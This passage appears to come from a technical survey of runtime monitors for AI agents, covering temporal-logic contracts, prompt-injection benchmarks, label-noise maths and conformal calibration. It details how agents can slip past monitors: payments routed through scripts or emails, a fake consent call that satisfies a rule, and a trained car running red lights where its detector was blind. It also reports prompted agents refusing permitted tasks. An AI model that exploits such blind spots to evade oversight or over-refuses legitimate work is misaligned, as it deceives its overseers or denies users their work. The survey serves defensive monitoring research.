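| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting and the second model achieved safety largely by refusing permitted tasks. When the procedure had ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. With a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

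The same contracts did worse when replayed on recorded runs, catching 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs from 23 models. When Xiao and colleagues corrected the single most influential predicate, whether the goal action had succeeded, the figure rose only to 75.4%. They conclude that the contracts missed the rest almost entirely because of gaps in coverage rather than misread events. Correcting one predicate can't rule out errors in all the others, but the conclusion is plausible because the log directly records whether a call happened or succeeded. For gemini-2.5-flash, the contracts caught only 54.7% of unsafe recorded runs, and the paper doesn't reconcile this with the 98% in the live test.

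AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in tool results, such as an email body, can take over an agent. ContrAgent's contracts blocked any consequential call whose target came from a tool result, did not appear in the user's request and was not on a list of legitimate targets. Across 22 models, this cut the rate of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. On gpt-4o, the rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed one fewer task. A filter that uses a language model to remove unneeded tools achieved a lower rate, 6.84%, with the same number of completed tasks, but added about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 for ContrAgent. ContrAgent's list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which a real deployment would not have.

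The other two benchmarks test scoring after an agent has acted. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records with safety labels, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Its combined score of 91.8% beat GPT-4o's 74.4% and a human baseline of about 89%, but a more elaborate system built on a language model scored higher. The unsafe records ContrAgent missed were harmful because of their meaning rather than their sequence of calls.

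On τ²-bench, which grades customer-service agents by the final state of a database, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain. It never completed a task four times without breaking a procedural rule. Most of this result comes from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, Claude 3.7's rates of completion without a violation were 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. A count of violations is a poor measure of harm unless we also know which rules the agent broke.

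### Other monitors built on tool calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, intervene while the model is still writing the call. In their system, Agent-C, R1 could read

Before(pay(payee = v), True, f: check_approval(payee = w), v == w && output(f) == "approved")

Before any payment to a payee v, the agent must have looked up v and received "approved". Unlike the LTL version, this formula covers every payee, including suppliers added later. A rule can also query a tool's current state through read-only functions that the tool's developers provide. It could therefore check the approvals database at the time of payment, even if the agent has outdated information.

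After the model writes a complete call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and runs a constraint solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again.

Every model that Kamath and colleagues tested with Agent-C in simulated retail and airline service followed the rules in 100% of runs. The design almost guarantees this, since only calls that pass the solver go through. The effect on completed work is more informative. Qwen3-32B completed 53% of ordinary retail tasks within the rules with Agent-C and 26% without it. In 17 retail tasks with a malicious user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful goal 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

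Some of the policies required the user's consent, which no existing tool recorded. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, whose only function is to record the user's approval in the trace. An agent that called it without asking the user would satisfy the rule.

VIGIL (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), built for agents that use packaged instructions and scripts from outside suppliers, also tracks values from one call to the next. In one run, an agent processing dashcam video estimated how the camera had moved and used the estimate to pick out moving objects. The rules required the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent validated only the final output. Each call looked acceptable by itself, but VIGIL found the violation because its rule required the value used to be the same one that had been validated.

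On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless runs. A language model reading the whole trace caught 48 violations and raised 5 false alarms. Li and colleagues labelled a run as violating only if they could identify the responsible events in the trace, so VIGIL's 96% detection rate applies to violations that leave evidence there.

Blocking alone can leave an agent stuck, repeating a forbidden call until it runs out of attempts. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines blocking with guidance. If an agent tries to book business class when the traveller has given no urgent reason, MENTOR blocks the booking and proposes the same flight in economy. It marks a call as unsafe if the call breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and it does not let the task end while duties remain unfulfilled. With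 MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini completed 61% of airline tasks on all five attempts, up from 34%.

MENTOR's labelling function uses a language model to turn the user's request and free-text tool results into structured events. The quality of that model can greatly affect how many tasks the agent completes. In one domain, a Qwen3 agent completed 80% of tasks on all three attempts when gpt-4.1 did the labelling, but only 2% when Llama 3.1 did. Without any monitor, the same agent completed 33% of tasks on all five attempts, which is a harder test than three, so a monitor with bad labels was worse than none. In another domain, the choice of labelling model made little difference.

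| System | When it checks | What its rules can express besides the order of calls |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | Before each call, or on a finished log | Numeric bounds; assumptions about the environment |
| Agent-C | While the model writes the call | Relations between the arguments and results of different calls; current tool state |
| VIGIL | Before each call, or on a finished log | The same value in two events; a response within a set number of events |
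| MENTOR | Before each call, optionally also during writing | Limits on arguments; open duties; labels for free text |

### From an English prohibition to predicates

Someone still has to translate the owners' English into these predicates, and all four teams used language models to draft rules. *GinSign*, a 2025 paper by English, Walker and colleagues, illustrates the separate parts of this translation with the instruction "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping."

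- Lifting replaces the phrases that describe events with placeholders: "The robot must prop1 and then prop2."
- Translation turns the lifted sentence into a formula, F(prop1 ∧ F prop2).
- Grounding connects each placeholder to something the system can test. Here prop1 becomes search(backpack) and prop2 becomes deliver(backpack, loading_dock).

A lifted formula can have the right structure and still make the monitor guard the wrong action. R1 is correctly lifted to (¬prop1 U prop2) ∨ G ¬prop1, but if a translator connects prop1 to "send an invoice" instead of "send a payment", the monitor will check invoices instead of payments.

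Published accuracy figures often left out the grounding step. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) observes that earlier systems often reported over 90% accuracy, typically on lifted formulas. The paper's benchmark, VLTL-Bench, has three simulated settings with fixed lists of actions and objects. It pairs each sentence with its correct formula, one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. The sentences avoid the official names, so a bench may appear as a "long chair". Existing systems lifted and translated these sentences reliably but did much worse when they had to ground the result.

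GinSign gives a small language model a signature, a complete list of the system's actions, objects and types. The model first picks the action, then picks each argument from the objects of the right type. The resulting formulas were logically equivalent to the correct ones in 95.5% of cases, about 1.4 times the best earlier score.

That success depends on the list, because GinSign assigns every placeholder to something in the signature, whether or not the signature contains what the writer meant. Given R3's "by any route", it would have to choose some listed action, perhaps send_email, and the result would be a valid, testable formula that covers only one route. VIGIL is safer here because it reports a clause as unsupported when it can't connect the clause to the events in the run. Its drafts can still be wrong in other ways. In one case, the language model turned a limit on bulk calendar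 changes into a limit on all calendar changes, and VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

### Events that nobody listed

An exact test shows only whether the event it specifies occurred. Suppose a monitor finds no forbidden payment among the events that the labelling function counts as payments. This shows that the agent made no forbidden payment only if the labelling function counts every event in which the agent pays somebody. The designer can check this in a board game or a small warehouse, but not for an agent with a web browser and a shell, because nobody can list all the events in which such an agent pays somebody.

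A shell leaves a bigger gap than the corporate card that nobody added to the labelling function. Suppose the agent writes and runs a script that sends a transfer request to the bank. The log records a shell call with the argument "python pay.py". Call(send_payment) is correctly false, and the formula for R1 remains satisfied even though the transfer goes through. Searching shell commands for the bank's address would also miss the transfer, because the address is inside the script.

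Lists of events that permit an action tend to improve with use, while lists of forbidden events may not. If a manager approves a supplier through a new web form that the labelling function doesn't recognise, the monitor will block a legitimate payment, somebody will complain, and the company will fix the list. But nobody will complain about an unlisted way to pay, so it can stay unlisted for years.

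In one of VIGIL's few misses, an agent ran a script called secure_archive.py, which created an archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between those two actions, but both happened inside the script and neither appeared in the trace. VIGIL makes a closed-world assumption, treating anything missing from the trace as something that did not happen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption requires a complete log and that the log does not capture computation inside an opaque script.

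On AgentDojo, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call, so a better test on tool calls could not have caught them. Some of these attacks only diverted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through the text of its reply.

### What it costs to cover more routes

The simplest remedy is to deny everything that isn't on a list of permitted actions. A call that takes an unlisted route is then blocked instead of becoming a silent violation. However, this approach has a high benign firing rate. When Li and colleagues compiled the same policies into permission lists with an earlier tool called Progent, it wrongly flagged 47 of the 80 harmless runs, because policies rarely list every safe command, path and argument. It also caught only 40 of the 72 violations, because it checked each call without using earlier ones. On AgentDojo, where the set of tools is small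 and fixed, its benign firing rate was about 15%. Permission lists suit agents with narrow jobs, but they lose most of their value once they include a general tool such as a shell, which can do almost anything that the list leaves out.

Classifying actions by their effect avoids some of this. VIGIL records a file read as the same kind of event whether the agent used a shell command, a dedicated tool or one field of a larger request. It does this using a catalogue of common commands and analysis of some scripts' source code. When it couldn't extract arguments, detection fell from 96% of violations to 64%. But the catalogue is itself a finite list that somebody has to maintain, and an effect isn't always visible in the command. The same web request could pay an invoice or only display it, depending on how the receiving site interprets the request.

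Owners can also extend the vocabulary when they discover a new route, and GinSign's translator can use the new signature without retraining. But owners often discover a route only after it has caused harm. When Xiao and colleagues added contracts learned from the AgentDojo attacks, successful attacks fell from 5.3% to 1.7%, but they tested on those same attacks, so the result measures only how well the method blocks known attacks. A company that extends its vocabulary should define "pay" once and have every rule refer to that definition. Otherwise someone may add card purchases to R1 and forget R2.

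For payments, the most effective measure may be to restrict the agent's access to payment credentials rather than to change the formula. If only the send_payment tool holds the bank credentials and the agent has no card, a script can't make the transfer, and "the agent called send_payment" is nearly equivalent to "the agent paid". Most of the remaining ways to pay involve other people. For example, the agent could email a colleague in accounts and ask them to settle the invoice, and the log would record an ordinary email.

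## Detection errors and how they build up along a trace

A monitor can catch an email asking a colleague to pay an invoice only if its labelling function can interpret the email's text. A language model or a trained classifier can do this, but either will sometimes be wrong, as will a classifier that infers what a tool does from its name. Even small error rates add up, because a temporal rule can depend on thousands of labels in a row.

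Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that the labelling function marks a proposition as true at a step where it is false. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that the function marks a proposition as true at a step where it is true.

### False alarms in a long run

Suppose the monitor checks each step for one forbidden event, and the agent never does anything forbidden. The chance of getting through one step without a false alarm is 1 − a. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − a)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

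1 − (1 − a)^n

If a = 0.1% and n = 10,000, the chance of no false alarm is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045, so the chance of at least one is above 99.99%.

| Steps in the run | At least one false alarm, a = 0.1% | At least one false alarm, a = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | above 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

On harmless runs of 10,000 steps, a labelling function that is right on 99.9% of steps has a benign firing rate of almost 100%. Lowering that rate to 1% requires a per-step false-positive rate, *a*, of about one in a million.

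How much false alarms matter depends on what happens when one is raised. The monitor raises an average of ten false alarms in 10,000 steps, and a company could have someone review ten alarms a year. But if an alarm ends the run, a false alarm will stop the agent after only about 1,000 steps on average.

Most alarms will also be false if violations are rare. Suppose the agent breaks the rule once in 10,000 steps and d is 95%. Over those steps, the monitor raises an average of 0.95 true alarms and ten false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are true.

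### Violations that take several detections

Some violations become visible only through a chain of events. To catch the slow leak under R3, an automaton might have to detect the agent reading, copying, summarizing, pasting and finally sending the customer data. If the labelling function misses any of these events, the automaton never reaches the "violated" state. If it detects each event with probability d and errors are independent, the chance of catching a violation that involves k events is d^k. For d = 95% and k = 5, this is about 77%. Catching 95% of such leaks would require a detection rate of about 99% for each event.

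Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real events. Suppose the monitor counts an event only when two detectors with independent errors both report it, each with a = 0.1% and d = 95%. The joint false-positive rate is one in a million, so the chance of a false alarm in 10,000 steps falls from above 99.99% to about 1%. But the joint detection rate is only 90%, and the chance of catching the five-event leak falls from 77% to 60%.

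### When errors are correlated

Both formulas assume that errors at different steps are independent, given what actually happened. That is rarely true of a classifier that reads similar emails from the same suppliers every week. If it misreads one invoice, it will probably misread the next one that uses the same template.

The per-step rates alone put only loose limits on the totals:

| | Errors always occur together | Independent errors | Errors overlap as little as possible |
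|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false alarm in 10,000 steps, a = 0.1% | 0.1% | above 99.99% | 100% |
| Catching a five-event violation, d = 95% | 95% | 77% | 75% |

Real cases fall in between. Suppose the 10,000 steps involve 100 suppliers with 100 steps each, and the classifier misreads either all of a supplier's messages or none of them. The chance of any false alarm is then 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. The average is still ten false alarms per run, because most runs have none but a few have a hundred about the same supplier.

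Correlation improves both figures in the table, but it makes the monitor more likely to miss every instance of a repeated violation. Suppose an agent leaks records by the same five-event route twenty times. With independent errors, the chance that the monitor misses all twenty leaks is less than one in a trillion. If the classifier either recognises this kind of leak every time or never does, the chance is 5%.

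### How long one wrong label lasts

An automaton's state carries over from one step to the next, so a wrong label at one step can affect its verdict at every later step. In their 2024 paper on noisy reward machines, Li and colleagues illustrate this with a mining robot that has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. The reward machine starts in a state for "no gold yet", moves to a second state when the robot digs up gold, and gives a reward of 1 if the robot then reaches the depot. Four cells of the grid contain gold and two contain worthless iron pyrite, which the robot can't reliably tell from gold. The robot has only an estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold.

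One of the pyrite cells has an estimate of 0.6. If the labelling function counts anything above 0.5 as true, it labels a dig there as "gold", and the robot's copy of the machine moves to the second state. Even if every later label is correct, the copy stays in the wrong state because no label leads back to "no gold yet", so the robot carries its pyrite to the depot and receives no reward.

The automaton for R1 has the same weakness. A single false "approved(v)" moves it from "waiting" to "cleared", where it accepts every later payment to v. A false positive on a permission therefore causes missed violations instead of a false alarm. If the labelling function makes this error at 0.1% of steps, there is a 63% chance that the automaton has cleared an unapproved supplier after 1,000 steps.

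How long the error lasts depends on the automaton's edges. If the company can withdraw approvals, a correctly detected withdrawal repairs the state. If the rule requires a fresh lookup immediately before each payment, a wrong label affects only one payment. Owners who can write a prohibition in two ways should probably choose the one that needs less memory.

Correct labels can also cause errors if they arrive late or in the wrong order. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson and Logan, 2026) mentions messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order, and dropped drone telemetry that causes spurious readings. If a payment's log entry arrives before the entry for its approval, the monitor for R1 goes to "violated" and stays there.

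### A probability for each machine state

A monitor can keep a probability for each state instead of committing to one. To do this, it first needs the probability that each proposition is true, given what the detector reported. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) calculate this with Bayes' rule. Their example is a robot in an office grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is there. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the cells, the sensor would fire correctly 198 times and falsely 106 times. When it fires, the probability that the cell has a coffee machine is therefore only 198/304, or about 65%.

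Let b_t(q) be the probability that the machine is in state q after step t. Let P_t(σ) be the probability that σ is the true set of propositions at step t, and let δ(q′, σ) be the state that the machine enters from q′ on reading σ. The update is

b_t(q) = Σ b_{t−1}(q′) · P_t(σ) · 1[δ(q′, σ) = q]

where the sum runs over all previous states q′ and all sets σ. The last factor is 1 if σ takes the machine from q′ to q, and 0 otherwise. In words, the new probability of a state is the total probability of all the ways to arrive there.

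Suppose the labelling function gives a 65% probability that an email approves supplier v, and the agent then certainly pays v without any further sign of approval. For R1, the probabilities are:

| After | waiting | cleared | violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The email | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
| The payment | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

A monitor that rounded 65% up to "true" would have reported that the prohibition was satisfied. The update instead shows a 35% chance of a violation, which might be enough for the owners to hold the payment.

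### Repeated looks at one object

This update treats the labels at different steps as independent, so it can be badly wrong when they concern the same object. Li and colleagues describe a robot that digs several times in a cell with an estimated 0.3 probability of containing gold. The update puts the probability that the robot has gold at 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two, and 1 − 0.7^k after k. The correct probability stays at 0.3 however often the robot digs, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't, and if the first dig produced none, later digs won't either.

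A monitor for the payment agent could make the same mistake with an ambiguous email. Suppose it rereads the email every morning and each time assigns a 30% probability that the email approves a supplier. After ten mornings, the update gives a 97% probability of "cleared", although the readings after the first added no new evidence.

The update also can't lower the probability of a state with no exit. Li and colleagues prove this with a small example. A hidden fact is true or false with equal probability and never changes, and the machine moves permanently to a second state if the fact is true. The first observation is uninformative, so the second state rightly gets a probability of 0.5. The next observation reveals that the fact is false. The correct probability is now 0, but the update can't bring it below 0.5 because no edge leads out of the second state. Similarly, a monitor that had given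 "cleared" a probability of 65% would keep it there even if the finance director explained that the email had never been an approval.

In a small grid, the robot can avoid counting evidence twice by updating its probabilities only the first time it digs in each cell. A monitor could likewise count each document once, but it would have to recognise forwarded copies and summaries as the same evidence. For larger problems, Li and colleagues train a neural network to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history, which they call temporal dependency modelling. The network can learn that a second dig adds nothing and that later evidence may overturn earlier evidence.

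*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the step-by-step update but uses more information. Its labelling function is a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The update uses each label's true-positive and false-positive rates and, for each machine state, a prior probability for each set of propositions. It then rescales the results to add up to 1, so a state's probability can fall if that state makes the latest labels unlikely, even if no edge leaves it. The machines also encode physical constraints. If a robot has to unlock a drawer before opening it, a false "drawer open" label can't move the machine ahead while the drawer is still locked. But the formula still treats the set of true propositions as a fresh draw at each step, so the problem of repeated looks remains.

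### Experiments with noisy reward machines

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the mining experiment with an adjustable level of error. With correct labels, every method tested was close to optimal. Rounding at 0.5 tolerated small errors but failed whenever an error pushed a cell across the threshold. Independent updating did poorly overall, usually because the robot learned to keep digging in the same cell. A version that accounted for the fact that repeated digs give the same result was much more robust.

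Two further tasks used images and hid part of the environment. In the first, a car must pass a traffic light to fetch a package and return home. Its camera faces forward, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection. In the second, a robot must make sure that three kitchen chores are done. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can't tell until it enters the kitchen. The 2024 paper describes what the trained agents did:

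| How the agent tracks the machine's state | Gold mining | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding at 0.5 | Digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | Often reverses through red lights | Does the chores |
| Independent updating | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Waits for green | Stays outside the kitchen |
| Temporal dependency modelling | Digs in several different cells | Waits for green | Does the chores |

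The car that reversed through red lights is the most important example for prohibitions. The light is red less than half the time, so when the car can't see it, rounding always gives "no violation". The car had therefore learned to cross where its labelling function couldn't detect the violation. Training penalised running red lights, but only when the car got home, and by then the car's copy of the machine had no record of the violation.

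The kitchen robot stayed outside because independent updating treated each step there as another one-in-three chance that a chore was done. After t steps, this gave a probability of 1 − (2/3)^t, which soon approaches 1. Rounding worked in the kitchen partly by luck, because it treated every chore as undone, which was often false but gave the robot a reason to go in and look.

Agents that used temporal dependency modelling did about as well as agents that saw the true labels, while agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress. In a separate robot task, all three ways of tracking the state produced good behaviour, but only temporal dependency modelling gave accurate probabilities on random test runs. The labels were uncertain mainly when the robot was near the cutoff distance for touching a pillar. The trained robots could avoid this by moving closer, so an agent can make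 its own labels more reliable if its training encourages this.

Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, without task-specific training, as a labelling function for the traffic-light task. It was nearly as effective as a model trained on correct labels, but it only had to identify the colour of one cell in a drawn grid, which is easy.

The weakness of temporal dependency modelling is that it needs a lot of labelled training data. The network learned from 2,000 episodes per task, with the true machine state known at every step. For R3, somebody would have to trace customer data through thousands of runs and mark when each leak happened, and real leaks may be too rare to learn from.

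A second line of work drops the assumption that the designer already has the right reward machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns the machine from noisy traces while the agent trains. The 2026 version by Parać and colleagues samples ten definite traces from each noisy one, setting each proposition to true with its estimated probability. A logic-learning program then looks for a simple machine that explains most of the samples. If the machine's final probabilities differ too much from the known outcomes of episodes, the program learns a new machine.

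The experiments tested detections that were correct with probability 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. By Bayes' rule, for 80% of coffee detections in the office grid to be correct, the sensor must be right about 99.5% of the time, so errors per step are rarer than the tested values may suggest. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first event the task required was noisy, or the sensors for the first two events if they could happen in either order.

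The comparison included ISA, which learns a machine but assumes the labels are correct, and Recurrent PPO, which uses a neural network with memory and no machine. In the first three tasks below, a robot moves around an office, and in the last three, a ball must touch coloured balls.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solved at every noise level | Much worse with noise | Never reliable |
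| Coffee and mail, then office | Solved at every noise level | Much worse with noise | Failed |
| Four places in order | Solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Failed with noise | Failed |
| Three colours in order | Solved at every noise level | Much worse with noise | Learned much more slowly |
| Three colours, order partly free | Solved at every noise level | Much worse with noise | Learned more slowly |
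| Four colours in order | Solved at every noise level | Failed even without noise | Failed |

Prob-IRM generally performed nearly as well as agents given a correct handcrafted machine, although it often took longer to train. ISA failed on four colours without noise because the way the experiment batched its examples caused a timeout, so this failure isn't evidence about labelling errors.

At a noise level of 0.8, Prob-IRM did well on sequences of up to three places, but its performance began to decline at four and dropped sharply at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of an error-free trace falls exponentially with the length of the task. If each required event has a 0.8 probability of appearing in a sampled trace, the trace contains all of them 51% of the time for a three-event task and 33% of the time for a five-event task.

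False positives also built up. When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handcrafted machine. With the handcrafted machine, a little probability moved into "task complete" at every step, and an episode ended once the final states held half the total probability. Prob-IRM's learned machine happened to accumulate probability there more slowly. A machine that expresses the owners' rule perfectly can therefore be a poor choice when labels are noisy.

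Rounding was again sensitive to the choice of threshold. With detections that were 80% reliable, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection and the agent learned nothing. In the 2024 version, when every sensor was noisy, training became impractically slow with detections less than about 75% reliable, and at 50% it didn't finish within 24 hours.

Prob-IRM uses the independent update, so it also produces false confidence. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the probability of having coffee rises from 65% to 96% when the robot stays in the same cell and gets the same reading twice more. They found little practical effect in their experiments, but the mining robots and the kitchen robot show that an agent can come to rely on this error. The risk may be greater in Prob-IRM because its reward is the change in the probabilities themselves, so an agent could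 earn reward by looking at the same thing again.

### When the error rate is unknown or changes

Prob-IRM assumes that the sensor model is known and fixed, and that the agent learns for certain when an episode ends and whether it succeeded. A human supervisor could supply that information for the coffee task, but nobody can tell the payment agent's owners at the end of the year whether customer data leaked. Parac, Ardon and colleagues also need a labelled sample, because they estimate their error rates by comparing the vision-language model's labels with correct ones.

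Such samples can be large. If a detector makes no false positives on 3,000 independent harmless steps, its owners can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate a is below 0.1%. To show that a is below one in a million, they would need about three million steps. Showing that the detection rate d is at least 95% would take only 59 violations, all detected, but a company may not have that many real ones. It could stage some, though staged violations may be easier to detect. Calibration data can also support formal guarantees if the detector is used in conditions similar to those in which the data was collected.

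The monitor's probabilities can be badly wrong if the detector's error rate changes after deployment. Suppose one step in 100 contains an approval, d is 95% and a is 0.1%. The detector's reports of an approval are then correct about 91% of the time. If a supplier redesigns its emails and a rises to 1%, the reports are correct only 49% of the time, but the monitor still gives each one a probability of 91%. If the owners know only that a lies between 0.1% and 1%, the monitor can at least show the range from 49% to 91%.

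The agent can also change the error rate by how it acts. A detection rate measured on randomly chosen actions doesn't apply to an agent that has learned which actions go undetected. In the traffic-light and kitchen experiments, Li and colleagues kept retraining the detectors on the agents' current behaviour, so that a mismatch between training and use couldn't explain the failures. The car still learned to reverse through red lights, because it couldn't see behind itself and retraining couldn't change that.

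Complaints about blocked payments will reveal a rise in false alarms, but not a fall in the detection rate. Random checks may not reveal it either. If one step in 10,000 is a violation and reviewers check 300 random steps, they have only a 3% chance of finding one. The company could instead plant test violations at regular intervals and count how many the monitor catches. That would reveal a falling detection rate fairly soon, but only for the kinds of violation it planted.

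## Calibrated predicates for images and other sensor data

A detector that reads camera images usually outputs a number, such as an estimated distance. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses the detector's past errors to determine how far to trust that number. It works for any detector, whatever the distribution of its errors, but new runs must resemble the old ones.

### Conformal prediction by hand

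Suppose a delivery robot must never come within 1 metre of a person, and it estimates the distance to the nearest person from camera images. Its owners record nine calibration runs with a laser that measures the true distance. Each run's score is the largest amount by which the robot's estimate exceeded the true distance. From smallest to largest, the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4 metres.

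Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the standard rule. With K calibration scores and an allowed failure probability δ, the error margin is the p-th smallest score, where

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean "round up". For K = 9 and δ = 0.2, p is 8, so the margin is 0.9 metres. When the camera estimates 2.5 metres, the monitor reports a distance of at least 1.6 metres. With a probability of at least 80%, such reports will be correct throughout a new run.

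This holds because, if every ordering of the nine old scores and the new run's score is equally likely, the new score has an 8-in-10 chance of being among the eight smallest. If it is among them, it can't exceed 0.9 metres.

A stricter guarantee needs more data. For δ = 0.1, p is 9 and the margin grows to 1.4 metres. For δ = 0.05, p is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the margin is infinite and the monitor can never report that the robot is safe. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 runs.

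Exchangeability means that every ordering is equally likely. It holds if the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. Successive frames of one video usually violate it, because each frame depends on what came before. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) therefore calibrates by whole trajectories, as the robot's owners did when they took one score per run.

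### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets that the owners might have collected, so the detection rate could be lower with the set they did collect. Suppose a company collects 19 independent violations and sets its alarm threshold at the lowest danger score that any of them received. Conformal prediction guarantees an average miss rate of at most 5%. But about 38% of companies that followed this procedure would get a threshold that misses more than 5% of violations, because their 19 examples happened to be easy to detect. With 59 violations, as in the earlier calculation for detection rates, only about 5% of companies would get such a threshold.

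The guarantee is also an average over different kinds of violation. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball that moves through a maze and must not hit the walls or a movable block, which appears only in the camera images. A filter checks each proposed action and brakes if the action looks dangerous. Mootz and colleagues calibrated each filter to miss 2% of dangerous actions and compared three encoders, networks that compress an image into a list of numbers.

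| Encoder that the filter uses | All dangerous actions missed | Block collisions missed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| The planner's, trained with safety labels as well | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| A separate one, trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the target to within sampling error. But the planner's encoder had discarded the block, so its filter missed 15% of the collisions the block caused. This didn't show in the overall figure because most of the dangerous actions involved walls. An owner who cares about one kind of violation has to calibrate on that kind separately.

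The bound on misses holds even for a useless classifier, which can meet it by refusing nearly everything. The bound therefore doesn't indicate how often the predicate fires on benign inputs.

### Calibrating before or after combining steps

A temporal rule combines many estimates, and the error margin depends heavily on whether calibration comes before or after they are combined. Hoxha and colleagues tested both orders on rules such as "the clearance ahead has stayed positive for the last K steps", whose STL robustness is the lowest clearance in the window.

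The rolling monitor estimates the current clearance from each new image, stores the estimates and takes their minimum over a time window. It calibrates the error at each step. The semantic-basis monitor uses a network trained to estimate the window's minimum directly, and calibrates the error in that estimate.

Here is a window of four steps, with distances in metres.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Minimum |
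|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True clearance | 20 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Estimate | 26 | 9.5 | 3.4 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Overestimate | 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The error of 6 metres is harmless because nothing was close at step 1. Calibrating after the combination gives this window a score of 0.4, while calibrating before it gives 6, because a margin for individual steps has to hold at whichever step has the minimum. A longer window has more chances to contain a large error, so it needs a larger margin. If errors were independent, a 90% guarantee for a two-step window would require each step's error to fall within the margin 94.9% of the time, rising to 99.4% for a 17-step window.

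The semantic-basis monitor avoids most of this growth but is harder to train. In the experiments, its network output 70 numbers per step, compared with 7 for the rolling monitor. It also handles only "and" and "or" combinations of temporal conditions that the designer chose before training, whereas the rolling monitor can evaluate any past-time rule up to the maximum window length.

Hoxha and colleagues tested the monitors on a simulated robot at a pedestrian crossing and on overhead images drawn from recorded traffic data from Waymo, a self-driving car company. All guarantees were at 90%. The random-moment version covers one randomly chosen moment of a run, while the whole-run version covers every moment at once. The table gives the error margin for the rule about clearance ahead and, in brackets, the share of moments the monitor certified as safe. Almost every moment was actually safe.

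| Test and guarantee | Monitor | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, random moment | Rolling | 0.21 (98.6%) | 0.38 (95.8%) | 2.25 (60.0%) |
| | Semantic-basis | 0.33 (98.9%) | 0.39 (96.7%) | 0.56 (87.4%) |
| Crossing, whole run | Rolling | 6.67 (53.0%) | 6.67 (49.1%) | 6.67 (36.2%) |
| | Semantic-basis | 5.78 (54.2%) | 5.82 (49.8%) | 5.61 (36.5%) |
| Waymo, random moment | Rolling | 0.91 (98.1%) | 1.64 (91.0%) | 2.94 (74.4%) |
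| | Semantic-basis | 0.81 (98.1%) | 0.82 (96.9%) | 1.91 (85.5%) |
| Waymo, whole run | Rolling | 4.27 (78.8%) | 4.27 (75.4%) | 4.27 (65.5%) |
| | Semantic-basis | 5.96 (70.7%) | 6.36 (64.1%) | 8.78 (40.7%) |

The rolling monitor's margin at the crossing grew about tenfold under the random-moment guarantee as K went from 1 to 16. The margin didn't grow under the stronger whole-run guarantee, because it already had to cover the worst error of the entire run. Hoxha and colleagues write that the rolling monitor regains the advantage on both benchmarks under the whole-run guarantee, but their results show that only for Waymo.

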